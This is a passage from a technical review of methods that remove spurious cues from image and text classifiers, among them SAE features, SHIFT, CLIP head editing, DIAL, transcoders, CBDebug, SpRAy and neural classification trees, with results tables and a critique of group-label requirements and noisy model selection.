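To suppress an artefact direction, a developer must already suspect a particular artefact and collect examples of it. Other methods split the network's representation into many parts and describe each part in words. A person or a program then reads the descriptions and switches off the parts unrelated to the task. In principle, this can expose a cue that no one suspected, and it can work without group labels.

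### Sparse autoencoders

Single entries of a representation are hard to name because most of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites the representation using a much larger set of directions, only a few of which are active for any one input. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the result as

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

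where x is the vector of activations at some point in the network, vᵢ is a fixed direction of length 1, fᵢ(x) is the amount of that direction in x, b is a constant vector and ε(x) is the remaining error. One direction together with its activation fᵢ is a "feature". Training the SAE minimises

reconstruction error + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ(x)|

The first term depends on the size of ε(x), and the second pushes most of the activations to zero. Neither term uses class labels or cue labels. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs with 64 times as many features as the original vector had entries.

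To name a feature, people read the texts on which it is most active and the words whose probabilities change when it is switched off. Crowd workers rated such features as significantly more interpretable than single neurons. Switching off feature i changes the activations to

x → x − fᵢ(x) vᵢ

This edit removes only the amount along vᵢ that the SAE assigned to the feature, whereas a projection would remove everything along vᵢ. If the feature is inactive on an input, the edit leaves the input's representation unchanged. The edit also cannot remove anything left in ε(x), which accounted for 1–15% of the variance in these SAEs. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) diagrams the features behind a biography classifier and separately marks the error terms that affect the classifier's output, because no one can name them.

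### SHIFT

Marks and colleagues used SAE features to correct a classifier consisting of a linear layer on Pythia-70M, a small language model. They trained the classifier on part of the Bias in Bios dataset that contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. Group balancing and Deep Feature Reweighting cannot work on such data, because there are no female professors or male nurses to give more weight to.

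Their procedure, SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), has four steps:

1. Estimate how much switching off each feature would change the classifier's loss on the training data.
2. Take the features with the largest effects, and have a person judge from each one's description whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Switch off the irrelevant ones.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same data with those features still off.

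Running the network again for every feature would take too long, so step 1 estimates each feature's effect on the loss by multiplying the slope of the loss by the change in activation. If a feature's activation is 2 and the loss falls by 0.3 for each unit of activation, switching the feature off should raise the loss by about 0.6. The slope can change as the activation falls, so Marks and colleagues computed it at ten points between the original activation and zero.

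This left 67 features. The researchers judged 55 irrelevant, including some that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women. They tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, "agreement with gender" is the share of predictions that match the person's gender, so 50% means the predictions don't depend on gender.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Agreement with gender | Worst-group accuracy |
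|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probe | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons chosen on balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features chosen on balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The concept bottleneck probe is a classifier that receives only the similarity between each text and a list of concepts. In the two rows labelled "chosen on balanced data", a program instead of a person selected the neurons or features to switch off, based on which contributed most to predicting gender. The program had access to labels that SHIFT did not use, yet its worst-group accuracy was 13 points below SHIFT's. Marks and colleagues could not apply human judgement to neurons because essentially none of them were interpretable.

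Gender still perfectly predicted profession in the retraining data, but the model did not start depending on gender again, because the features that carried gender information stayed off. This is a severe test of the method, but a narrow one, since it covered only one small model and two professions. The researchers who judged the features had also designed the dataset, so they knew that gender was the cue.

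### Comparison with ordinary probes

If SAE features match the concepts a model uses, they should also help people train good probes from scarce or messy data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with the language model Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they selected up to 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these SAE probes with five ordinary methods applied to the original representation.

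A simulated practitioner tried every available method and kept the one with the best validation score. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. SAE probes gave no meaningful benefit when examples were scarce, classes were unequal in size or some labels were wrong. These probes often did worse than logistic regression when the test inputs differed from the training inputs.

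Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a small advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset, using each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes of this kind did better on 19.6% of 60 tasks when the competing probes used only the last token (a word or part of a word). When they added a better ordinary probe that could also use the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7%. They also compared eight SAE designs published over about 14 months. The newer ones performed slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

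One of their experiments resembled SHIFT. They took SAE probes that had failed on altered inputs, had a language model rank each probe's eight features by relevance, and kept only the top ones. This raised the AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. For a third task, the paper reports a rise of 0.077 but concludes that all eight features were needed, so the change was probably a fall. The gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the altered inputs, so spurious features were not the main reason for the failures.

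SAE features revealed a spurious cue in a dataset of human and ChatGPT text. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space, so a feature that responded mainly to full stops separated the two with an AUC of 0.82. But Kantamneni and colleagues found the same cue with an ordinary probe, by running it on 2.8 million tokens of other text and seeing that it responded most to punctuation.

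These results weaken the general case for SAEs more than the case for SHIFT. Kantamneni and colleagues measured how well probes predict a label, which they acknowledge is only a proxy for usefulness, and they do not reject SAEs entirely. They also accept that an ordinary probe can reveal only the single most relevant coarse feature, while an SAE probe can be divided into parts. SHIFT depends on that division. A probe fitted to male professors and female nurses finds a direction that may mix gender with profession, and its score does not show which part to remove.

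A 2025 study by Gallifant and colleagues found that SAE probes using every feature across all tokens beat ordinary probes on safety-related datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues reply that the ordinary probes in that study used only one token.

### Attention heads in CLIP

CLIP can classify images without training on the task. A developer writes a description of each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird", and CLIP turns the descriptions and the image into vectors in the same space. It predicts the class whose description vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image vector.

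This shared space also lets researchers describe parts of the image network in words. In the transformer version of CLIP, the image vector is a sum of contributions from separate components, including the attention heads, which move information between parts of the image. Researchers can therefore calculate how much each head contributes to the score for "waterbird". In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) matched each head with a set of text descriptions. A person can read these descriptions and remove the heads that seem to encode location. This approach inspired SHIFT.

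Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, object that reading the descriptions takes a lot of work and is often inconclusive. Their method, Locate-Then-Correct (LTC), finds the heads by analysing mistakes on images whose background does not match the bird:

1. For each image, find the head with the largest effect on the choice between the classes.
2. Calculate how often each head comes first among the misclassified images and among the correctly classified ones.
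3. Treat heads that come first clearly more often among the mistakes as spurious, and those that come first more often among the correct answers as useful.
4. Replace the output of each spurious head with its average over the dataset.
5. Strengthen the class information in the useful heads.

Suppose ten heads ever come first, which sets the threshold at 1/10. A head that comes first in 30% of the mistakes and 10% of the correct answers exceeds it and counts as spurious. For step 5, a language model lists visual differences between the classes, and CLIP turns each difference into a direction u. The edit is

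z → z + u (z · u)/(u · u)

which doubles the part of the head's output z that lies along u.

Yeo and colleagues compared LTC with RoboShot, a method by Adila and colleagues that edits the whole image vector. RoboShot uses a language model to identify harmful and helpful features, then removes the harmful directions and amplifies the helpful ones. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for three versions of CLIP, from smallest to largest.

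| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited CLIP | 49.7% | 44.5% | 50.3% |
| Heads chosen from descriptions | 62.3% | 61.8% | 58.7% |
| RoboShot | 57.5% | 70.5% | 60.7% |
| LTC | 73.3% | 74.6% | 71.3% |
| LTC with groups inferred by CLIP | 61.8% | 75.5% | 73.7% |

According to the paper's abstract, LTC improves worst-group accuracy by over 50% compared with methods that need no training. On Waterbirds, LTC leads by more than 50 percentage points only against Ortho-Cali, a method that edits the text vectors, on the largest model. Ortho-Cali scored 18.1% there, far below unedited CLIP. LTC's largest gain over unedited CLIP is 31 points. LTC also uses background labels to find the mismatched images. CLIP can predict the backgrounds instead, but this lowers accuracy by 11.5 points on the smallest model.

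Removing the spurious heads helped, but strengthening the useful ones helped more. Editing random heads worked poorly, so the choice of heads mattered. The gains were much smaller on CounterAnimal, a test with 45 classes of animals in unusual surroundings. LTC raised the accuracy of ViT-L/14 there only from 66.1% to 66.3%, while removing heads chosen from their descriptions instead lowered it to 62.5%.

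LTC can also correct a trained classifier. On Waterbirds, it raised the worst-group accuracy of a classifier trained with Just Train Twice on ViT-L/14 features from 81.6% to 89.6%.

Yeo and colleagues then looked for heads that helped CLIP identify the background itself, and found a different head from the one LTC had removed. Switching off this new head greatly reduced CLIP's ability to recognise backgrounds, while switching off LTC's head had much less effect. They concluded that LTC's head links backgrounds to types of bird. Someone who saw only that its descriptions mentioned scenery could have labelled both heads "location" and removed useful knowledge about backgrounds along with the link. For gender and occupation, the same heads performed both roles.

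### Projection in the shared space

Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju (2026), in *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders*, combine SAE features with CLIP's text descriptions. Their method, DIAL, needs only the name of the cue, such as "land background". CLIP uses the name to sort the images into those that seem to show the cue and those that do not. DIAL then scores every SAE feature j by

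S(j) = (average activation with the cue − average activation without it) × cos(fⱼ, e)

Here fⱼ is the feature's direction and e is CLIP's text vector for the cue. A feature scores highly if it is more active on images with the cue and points in a similar direction to e. Yalavarthi and colleagues adapted this from a 2024 test of SAEs by Karvonen and colleagues, which used labelled data to find the features tied to a known cue, set them to zero and measured the effect.

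DIAL takes the features that account for a chosen share of the total score and removes the space they span:

e_clean = ê − λ QQᵀê

where ê is the image vector as reconstructed by the SAE, the columns of Q are perpendicular directions that cover the space, and λ sets the strength of the edit. DIAL edits only images that lie unusually far from the average of their predicted class or disagree with their nearest neighbours. A variant, DIAL+, looks for the cue as well, by finding features whose removal changes the predictions on those images.

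Projection worked better than setting the features to zero, probably because it also removes related features that the search missed. Suppose an image contains a "pond" feature and a "lake" feature whose directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Setting "pond" to zero leaves "lake" at full strength, while projecting out the "pond" direction reduces "lake" to 60% of its original length. But if "webbed feet" had a similarity of 0.6 with "pond", the projection would also reduce it to 80% of its length, so entanglement is still a risk.

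The next table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, then average accuracy.

| Method | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited CLIP | 41.4 / 68.5% | 31.9 / 83.7% |
| RoboShot | 54.4 / 71.9% | 45.2 / 64.4% |
| Ideal Words | 60.3 / 79.2% | 64.2 / 87.7% |
| DIAL | 52.8 / 71.9% | 68.7 / 82.6% |
| DIAL+ | 42.3 / 68.5% | 69.2 / 82.3% |
| TIE, with background labels | 71.4 / 79.8% | 78.8 / 84.1% |

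Ideal Words edits the text instead of the image, by averaging descriptions that combine a class with each background, such as a waterbird on water and a waterbird on land. It beat DIAL on the smaller model and came within five points of it on the larger one. TIE, which shifts the image vectors along directions taken from text, did best on both models but used a background label for every image.

DIAL did better on CelebA, where it raised ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy from 73.4% to 85.2%, and on skin lesions, where it raised worst-group accuracy from 42.2% to 68.4%. Yalavarthi and colleagues suggest that land and water backgrounds are too varied for a short description to capture.

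These figures are not comparable with those of Yeo and colleagues, who measured 70.5% for RoboShot on a ViT-L/14 model, against 45.2% here. The unedited models also differed by almost 13 points. Classification from written descriptions evidently depends on details of the set-up, perhaps including the pretrained model and the wording of the descriptions.

### Transcoder circuits

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a network but not how one layer's features produce the next layer's. A cross-layer transcoder instead learns to imitate part of the computation. For each layer l of a transformer, it turns the input of the layer's MLP (the block that processes each position separately) into a sparse set of features zˡ, then predicts the block's output from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

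ŷˡ = Σ W^(k→l) zᵏ, summed over layers k = 1 to l

The weights W are the same for every input, so researchers can use them to trace how features affect one another across layers. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, trained such transcoders on image transformers and used one to correct a linear classifier on CLIP's ViT-B/32 features. They listed the features that influenced predictions on Waterbirds training images with land backgrounds and made a second list for images with water backgrounds. They kept the features on both lists and replaced the activations of features on only one list with their averages.

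| Edit | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 48% |
| SAE features | 99% | 53% |
| Features of a newer SAE design | 97% | 56% |
| SpLiCE, concepts chosen by hand | 97% | 60% |
| Transcoder features | 95% | 71% |
| Random active features | 100% | 22% |

Chen and colleagues describe the gains as 23% for the transcoder and 5% for the SAE, but these are percentage points. The relative gains are 48% and 10%.

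The paper reports results for only two of the four groups, so it does not establish that the edit reduced the classifier's dependence on the background. An edit that made the classifier predict "waterbird" more often would also raise accuracy on waterbirds on land, and most of its new errors might be on landbirds on water. Such shifts can happen, since switching off random features (last row) made the classifier predict "landbird" more often.

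The selection rule could also pick out features of the birds themselves, because nearly all the Waterbirds training images with a land background show landbirds. A feature specific to landbirds could appear only on the land list, and the edit would then remove it as if it were background. The rule is automatic, but it needs background labels to sort the images and does not check what each feature means.

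Chen and colleagues also use transcoders to search for unknown cues. They flag a concept as spurious if the network connects it strongly to a class but it rarely appears with that class in images from several datasets. The method flagged graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, in agreement with earlier work. It would miss a cue that usually accompanies the class, such as water behind ducks, because it classifies strong and frequent connections as causal.

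### Deleting concepts and retraining

A concept bottleneck model first scores an input on a set of named concepts, such as "hooked beak" or "beach", and then predicts the class from those scores alone, usually with a sparse linear layer. A person can delete a concept so that the final layer can no longer use its score.

In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) had six people do this with two kinds of model. PIP-Net learns 100–200 concepts and presents them as small patches of training images. Post-hoc CBM uses CLIP to score about 10–30 concepts described in words. The table gives average worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and on MetaShift's cats and dogs.

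| Edit | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Deletion | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

Deletion alone helped PIP-Net slightly but made Post-hoc CBM worse, probably because so few of its concepts remained. Ordinary retraining let similar background concepts replace the deleted ones. After users removed concepts such as "lake" and "forest", the retrained Post-hoc CBM relied on "water" for waterbirds and "bamboo" for landbirds.

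CBDebug, Enouen and Galhotra's own method, uses the deleted concepts to correct the training data. It records their scores v for every image and trains a classifier to tell the real pairs of scores and labels (v, y) from pairs in which the labels have been shuffled. If η is the estimated probability that a pair is shuffled, the image gets the weight

u = η/(1 − η)

With a perfect classifier, this equals p(v)p(y)/p(v, y), which is large for combinations that are rarer than they would be if v and y were independent. If the deleted concepts identified the Waterbirds background exactly, the weights would be 14.7 for waterbirds on land, 5.2 for landbirds on water, 0.78 for landbirds on land and 0.27 for waterbirds on water. Background and class would then be independent in the weighted data, although landbirds would still outnumber waterbirds. CBDebug also adds material from the deleted concepts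 to images with low weights without changing their labels, for instance by mixing a picture of bamboo into a photograph of a waterbird on a lake.

The results vary widely. For Post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds, the standard deviation across sessions was 16 points, and reweighting scored slightly higher without the added material, at 55.6%. When a language model replaced the human judges, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 8.7% to 51.3% but lowered average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%.

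### How far to trust the names

The main advantage of naming features is that a person can correct a classifier even when the data contain no counterexamples, as in SHIFT. CBDebug extends this by turning judgements about a few concepts into an approximate cue label for every image. Both methods depend on accurate descriptions, and Kantamneni and colleagues found some that were badly wrong. One SAE feature identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A person who trusted that description would have removed the most useful feature for the task.

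A description can also be too broad, even if it is accurate on the texts used to write it. A feature described as "mentions of living rooms" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 after they were translated into French, because it was not active on the French phrase. If "living room" were a spurious cue, switching off this feature would remove the classifier's dependence on it in English texts but not in French ones.

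A language model asked to name the cues may overlook one. RoboShot did little to reduce gender bias in recognising occupations, and Yeo and colleagues suspect that the language model's safeguards kept it from naming gender as a source of bias. People who judge features by hand may have many to check, because one cue can be spread across them. SHIFT required people to judge 67 features in a very small model, for the task of choosing between two professions. A larger model and a harder task could involve far more, and the retrained classifier could still use any gender-related feature that the judges missed.

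## Group labels, model selection and independent comparisons

Every correction needs information about which correlation to discard, and methods differ widely in what the developer has to supply. SHIFT needed no group labels because people judged 67 features instead. The last row of the table lists two 2026 methods, gradient probes and neural classification trees, that are meant to need only class labels.

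| What the developer supplies | Corrections | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Group labels for training and validation examples | Group DRO, group weighting, group subsampling | Training the network and choosing settings |
| Group labels for held-out examples | Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) | Fitting the last layer and choosing settings |
| Group labels for validation examples, sometimes only a few | Just Train Twice, AFR, SELF | Choosing settings |
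| Cue labels for a sample | INLP, RLACE, LEACE, P-ClArC, RR-ClArC | Finding the cue's direction |
| Cue and class labels for a sample | JSE, SPLINCE | Finding the cue's direction and protecting the class |
| The cue's name | DIAL | Finding features related to the cue |
| A person's judgement of named features | SHIFT, CBDebug | Choosing what to remove |
| A teacher's judgement of edited images | Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) | Labelling new images and deciding when to stop |
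| Class labels only | Gradient probes, neural classification trees | Finding the cue or the groups |

The labels used to choose a method's settings are easy to overlook. Just Train Twice trains without group labels, but its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 24 points lower when its developers chose the settings by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels to measure. JSE, the method of Holstege and colleagues, needs a cue label and a class label for each example. Together these make a group label, so the natural methods to compare it with are Group DRO and DFR, which also use group labels.

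Delzer and Bender point out that Group DRO and DFR need examples from every group, and that the ClArC methods need at least one class that occurs both with and without the cue. CFKD can start with no examples in the minority groups because it generates the missing images.

### Clustering heatmaps

The program that exposed the aeroplane classifier's use of padding was an early form of automatic group discovery. Its method, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), sorts images by what the network relied on:

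1. Compute a heatmap h for every image, either over the pixels or over the activations of a later layer.
2. Link each heatmap to its nearest neighbours. Linked heatmaps i and j get the similarity sᵢⱼ = e^(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²/2σ²), and all other pairs get 0.
3. Put the similarities in a matrix S and each heatmap's total similarity in a diagonal matrix D. Find the eigenvectors of I − D⁻¹S with the smallest eigenvalues, and use each image's entries in them as its coordinates.
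4. Group the images by these coordinates, and have a person decide which groups reflect reliance on a cue.

If the heatmaps form two sets with no links between them, the third step places each set at a single point. For a boat classifier, one set might be bright over the hull and the other over the water. A person can then label hundreds of images at once.

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on five image tasks. For each task except Follicles, they built two versions of 1,000 images each. In the symmetric version, 98% of the images in one class lack the cue and 98% of those in the other have it. In the asymmetric version, half the images in one class have the cue and 98% of those in the other lack it.

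| Dataset | Class to predict | Spurious cue | Labels from SpRAy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | Nearly perfect |
| CelebA Smiling | Smiling or not | Opacity of an added watermark | Usable in the symmetric version |
| CelebA Blond | Blond hair or not | Sex of the person | Unusable |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue with or without cancer | Colour cast of the hospital's images | Usable in the asymmetric version |
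| Follicles | Maturity of an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle | Usable |

Some of these labels are barely usable. In the symmetric Smiling data, SpRAy placed 30 unsmiling faces in the minority group, and only six of them belonged there. It did well on the Squares images, where the cue is simple and easy to see, but failed when the cue was sex, which involves many parts of a face.

SpRAy sometimes found a different cue from the intended one. It grouped Camelyon17 images by a black bar that appeared in only one class, and CelebA Blond images by background colour. Those could be real spurious cues, but they didn't help Delzer and Bender label the cue they were studying. Standard clustering algorithms almost never gave usable groups, so the researchers outlined the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots. They knew what they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could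 have found the same clusters.

### Using the network's mistakes

Gradient probes, the method of Vitry and colleagues, start from the concept vectors into which they decompose a network's activations. To find out which concepts are spurious, they ask how the activations of a misclassified image would have to change to correct the answer. If a is the vector of activations and L is the loss, they take one large step:

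a′ = a − d∇L

The network's weights stay as they are. A missed waterbird usually still looks like a waterbird, so the step often adds water, which was missing from the picture. For a landbird that the network took for a waterbird, the step often removes water. The score of a concept is

S = ½ (rise in its active share among missed examples + fall in its active share among false alarms)

Suppose the water concept is active in 20% of missed waterbirds before the step and 90% after, and in 90% of false alarms before and 30% after. Its score is the average of the rise and the fall, ½(0.7 + 0.6) = 0.65. Vitry and colleagues treat concepts that score above 0.55 as spurious and subtract them from the activations at test time.

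| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, unedited | Flagged concepts removed | Random concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |

The method needs no retraining and no cue labels, but these scores are far below those of methods that use group labels. The researchers also set the threshold using experiments on Waterbirds and coloured digits, where they knew the cue. CelebA is the fairer test because they reused the Waterbirds settings there. On the coloured digits, removing the flagged concepts lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to between 15.0% and 30.4%, depending on the held-out data. This may be because colour and shape shared directions. The method also has little information to use when a network makes few mistakes on the held-out set, or when that set contains no images with the cue.

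Just Train Twice uses a network's mistakes once, to decide which examples to copy. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) builds the mistakes into the classifier. Its neural classification tree (NCT) starts with one output per class. After a round of training, each output splits into an "easy" branch for the examples the network classified correctly and a "hard" branch for the others. The network then learns to predict the branch as well as the class, and the process can repeat. At test time, the predicted branch shows both the predicted class and whether the image resembles examples the network got wrong during training.

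Garg and colleagues calculate how well this should separate the minority groups. If the cue matches the class in a share ρ of the examples, and the first round's prediction differs from the cue in a share ε, then

minority share of the mistakes = (1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, the share is 72%, although minority groups make up only 5% of the data. It drops to 17% when ε = 0.2. The method therefore depends on the network following the cue closely at first, and fails if the minority examples are easy to learn.

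On Waterbirds, the hard landbird branch received 82.2% of the landbirds on water, and the easy branch kept 92.3% of the landbirds on land. Although these rates are good, the training set has only 184 landbirds on water, compared with 3,498 on land. At these rates, the hard branch would receive about 151 landbirds on water, and the easy branch would fail to keep about 269 landbirds on land. If most of those 269 went to the hard branch, they would outnumber the landbirds on water there. Garg and colleagues acknowledge this risk. On skin lesions, the hard branch received only 47.3% of the benign lesions without patches.

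NCT's worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA, compared with 63.3% and 40.3% for standard training and 92.5% and 84.4% for ExMap, an earlier method that clusters heatmaps. The comparison figures come from earlier papers. The CelebA result is stronger evidence than the Waterbirds one, because the Waterbirds validation set is balanced by group, which helps even a developer who never sees the group labels. On skin lesions, NCT was only slightly better than standard training, with an AUC of 0.959 against 0.957. On a set of digits in which one digit was rare, it did no better than standard training (93.7% against 93.9%).

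### Choosing among candidate models

Most corrections have settings, such as the layer to edit or the strength of a penalty. A developer tries several combinations and keeps the one that does best on the validation set, so a misleading validation set can result in poor settings for a good method.

A validation set can mislead model selection if it contains the same correlation as the training data. Suppose one classifier uses only the background, and another uses only the bird and is right 90% of the time in every group. At the usual Waterbirds proportions, the first scores 95% and the second 90%, so choosing by average accuracy selects the classifier that uses the background. Delzer and Bender saw similarly misleading validation accuracy in their uncorrected networks. On symmetric Camelyon17, the network was 99.0% accurate on the skewed validation set but 55.3% accurate on a balanced test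 set.

Choosing by worst-group accuracy avoids this problem, but the smallest group may contain very few examples. If a classifier's true accuracy on a group is p, the accuracy measured on n independent examples has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a classifier with a true accuracy of p = 0.8 tested on n = 10 examples, the standard error is √(0.16/10) = 0.126, or about 13 percentage points. Such a classifier gets all ten right 11% of the time and six or fewer right 12% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, a classifier with a true accuracy of 70% would score higher than this one in about 22% of comparisons and tie in another 18%. Reducing the standard error to two points would take 400 examples.

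Garg and colleagues build this uncertainty into their rule for when to stop splitting the tree. They accept a deeper tree if its worst score is no more than 1.96 standard errors below the best so far. With only ten examples in the worst group and a best score of 80%, the rule would allow a drop of 25 points.

Trying many settings makes the problem worse. In most of Delzer and Bender's datasets, each minority group had two validation images. They selected models by average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the four groups, so one minority image could change the result by 12.5 points. Suppose a developer tries 100 models, each of which correctly classifies 40% of each minority group. If their results were independent, there would be a 93% chance that at least one model got all four minority images right.

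Similar errors occurred in practice. On asymmetric CelebA Blond, P-ClArC generalised best when inserted at layer 6, but validation accuracy was highest at layer 1. On Follicles, the version that Delzer and Bender selected scored 76.6% on the test set, while the same settings with a pattern-based concept vector would have scored 81.1%. On symmetric Smiling with SpRAy labels, the RR-ClArC model they selected scored only 57.0%, but another of the top 20 candidates would have done about as well as the model they selected with true labels. The noisy labels had therefore still allowed a good correction, but the mislabelled validation images led them to select the wrong model.

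Accuracy measured on a small test group also has sampling error. The CelebA test set contains only 180 blond men, so an accuracy of 88% on them has a standard error of 2.4 points. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* reports a gain over Group DRO of 1.3 points on CelebA, which is smaller than that standard error. Methods tested on the same images share some of this error, but small differences between published figures are still weak evidence that one method is better than another.

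### Five corrections on small, biased datasets

Delzer and Bender designed their comparison to resemble medical projects, where images are scarce and the validation set has the same bias as the training set. They split each 1,000-image dataset into 800 training images, with eight in each minority group, and 200 validation images. The Follicles dataset has 1,507 images and a weaker natural correlation. For each dataset, Delzer and Bender trained one ResNet-18 from random parameters and applied all five corrections to it. DFR, Group DRO and the two ClArC methods used true labels. The next table gives average group accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent.

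| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
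| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
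| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |
| Mean of the nine | 64.7 / 22.3 | 68.8 / 35.8 | 71.3 / 48.4 | 75.2 / 47.9 | 78.9 / 60.5 | 84.1 / 63.4 |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets and the highest worst-group accuracy on four. It led RR-ClArC by about five points in average group accuracy but only three in worst-group accuracy. On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD left average group accuracy unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy. The researchers could not tell why, because judging whether an edited tissue image is realistic requires expert knowledge.

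Bender helped propose CFKD and Delzer helped extend it, so their comparison is not an independent test of the method. The set-up also favoured CFKD, because they replaced the human teacher with a second network trained on group-balanced data, and no other method had that information. This network also guided model selection, so CFKD did not depend on validation accuracy in groups of two images.

Delzer and Bender, by contrast, tested DFR and Group DRO under conditions that the methods' developers had warned against or not intended. For DFR, they refitted the last layer on 32 images that the network had already trained on, because holding back other images would have changed the starting network for every method. In most cases the network already classified all 32 correctly, which left almost no error to learn from. On Follicles, where DFR came second, they had 372 images for this step, and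 the network had classified only 81.6% of them correctly. They also applied Group DRO to networks that had finished training, though developers normally use it from the start of training.

The results come from one network per dataset and one architecture, and the Follicles test set has only about 150 images. Computation time also matters, since fine-tuning with P-ClArC usually took one to two minutes, while CFKD required training an image generator and making four edited versions of every image.

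Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with SpRAy labels wherever these were usable. CFKD needs no such labels, so its scores stay the same.

| Dataset | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 / 5.0 | 64.2 / 49.0 | 76.1 / 39.7 | 86.8 / 75.2 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.8 / 45.2 | 76.8 / 56.0 | 76.2 / 32.2 | 90.4 / 73.8 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 54.0 / 18.8 | 59.6 / 40.8 | 64.6 / 34.6 | 57.0 / 12.6 |
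| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 77.5 / 57.5 | 77.0 / 38.6 | 76.5 / 32.2 | 75.8 / 34.7 |
| Follicles | 76.1 / 66.7 | 73.5 / 59.3 | 78.3 / 66.7 | 68.8 / 45.8 |

Over these five datasets, average group accuracy fell by three to four points for DFR and the two ClArC methods and by about one point for Group DRO. Some individual changes are hard to attribute to the labels. On symmetric Squares, SpRAy mislabelled only about three images in 1,000, yet RR-ClArC's worst-group accuracy rose from 53.6% to 75.2%. On symmetric Smiling, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose from 4.8% to 40.8%, even though the labels were much worse. Changes this large suggest that chance in model selection affected many scores in both tables.

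### Have representation edits beaten data-based corrections?

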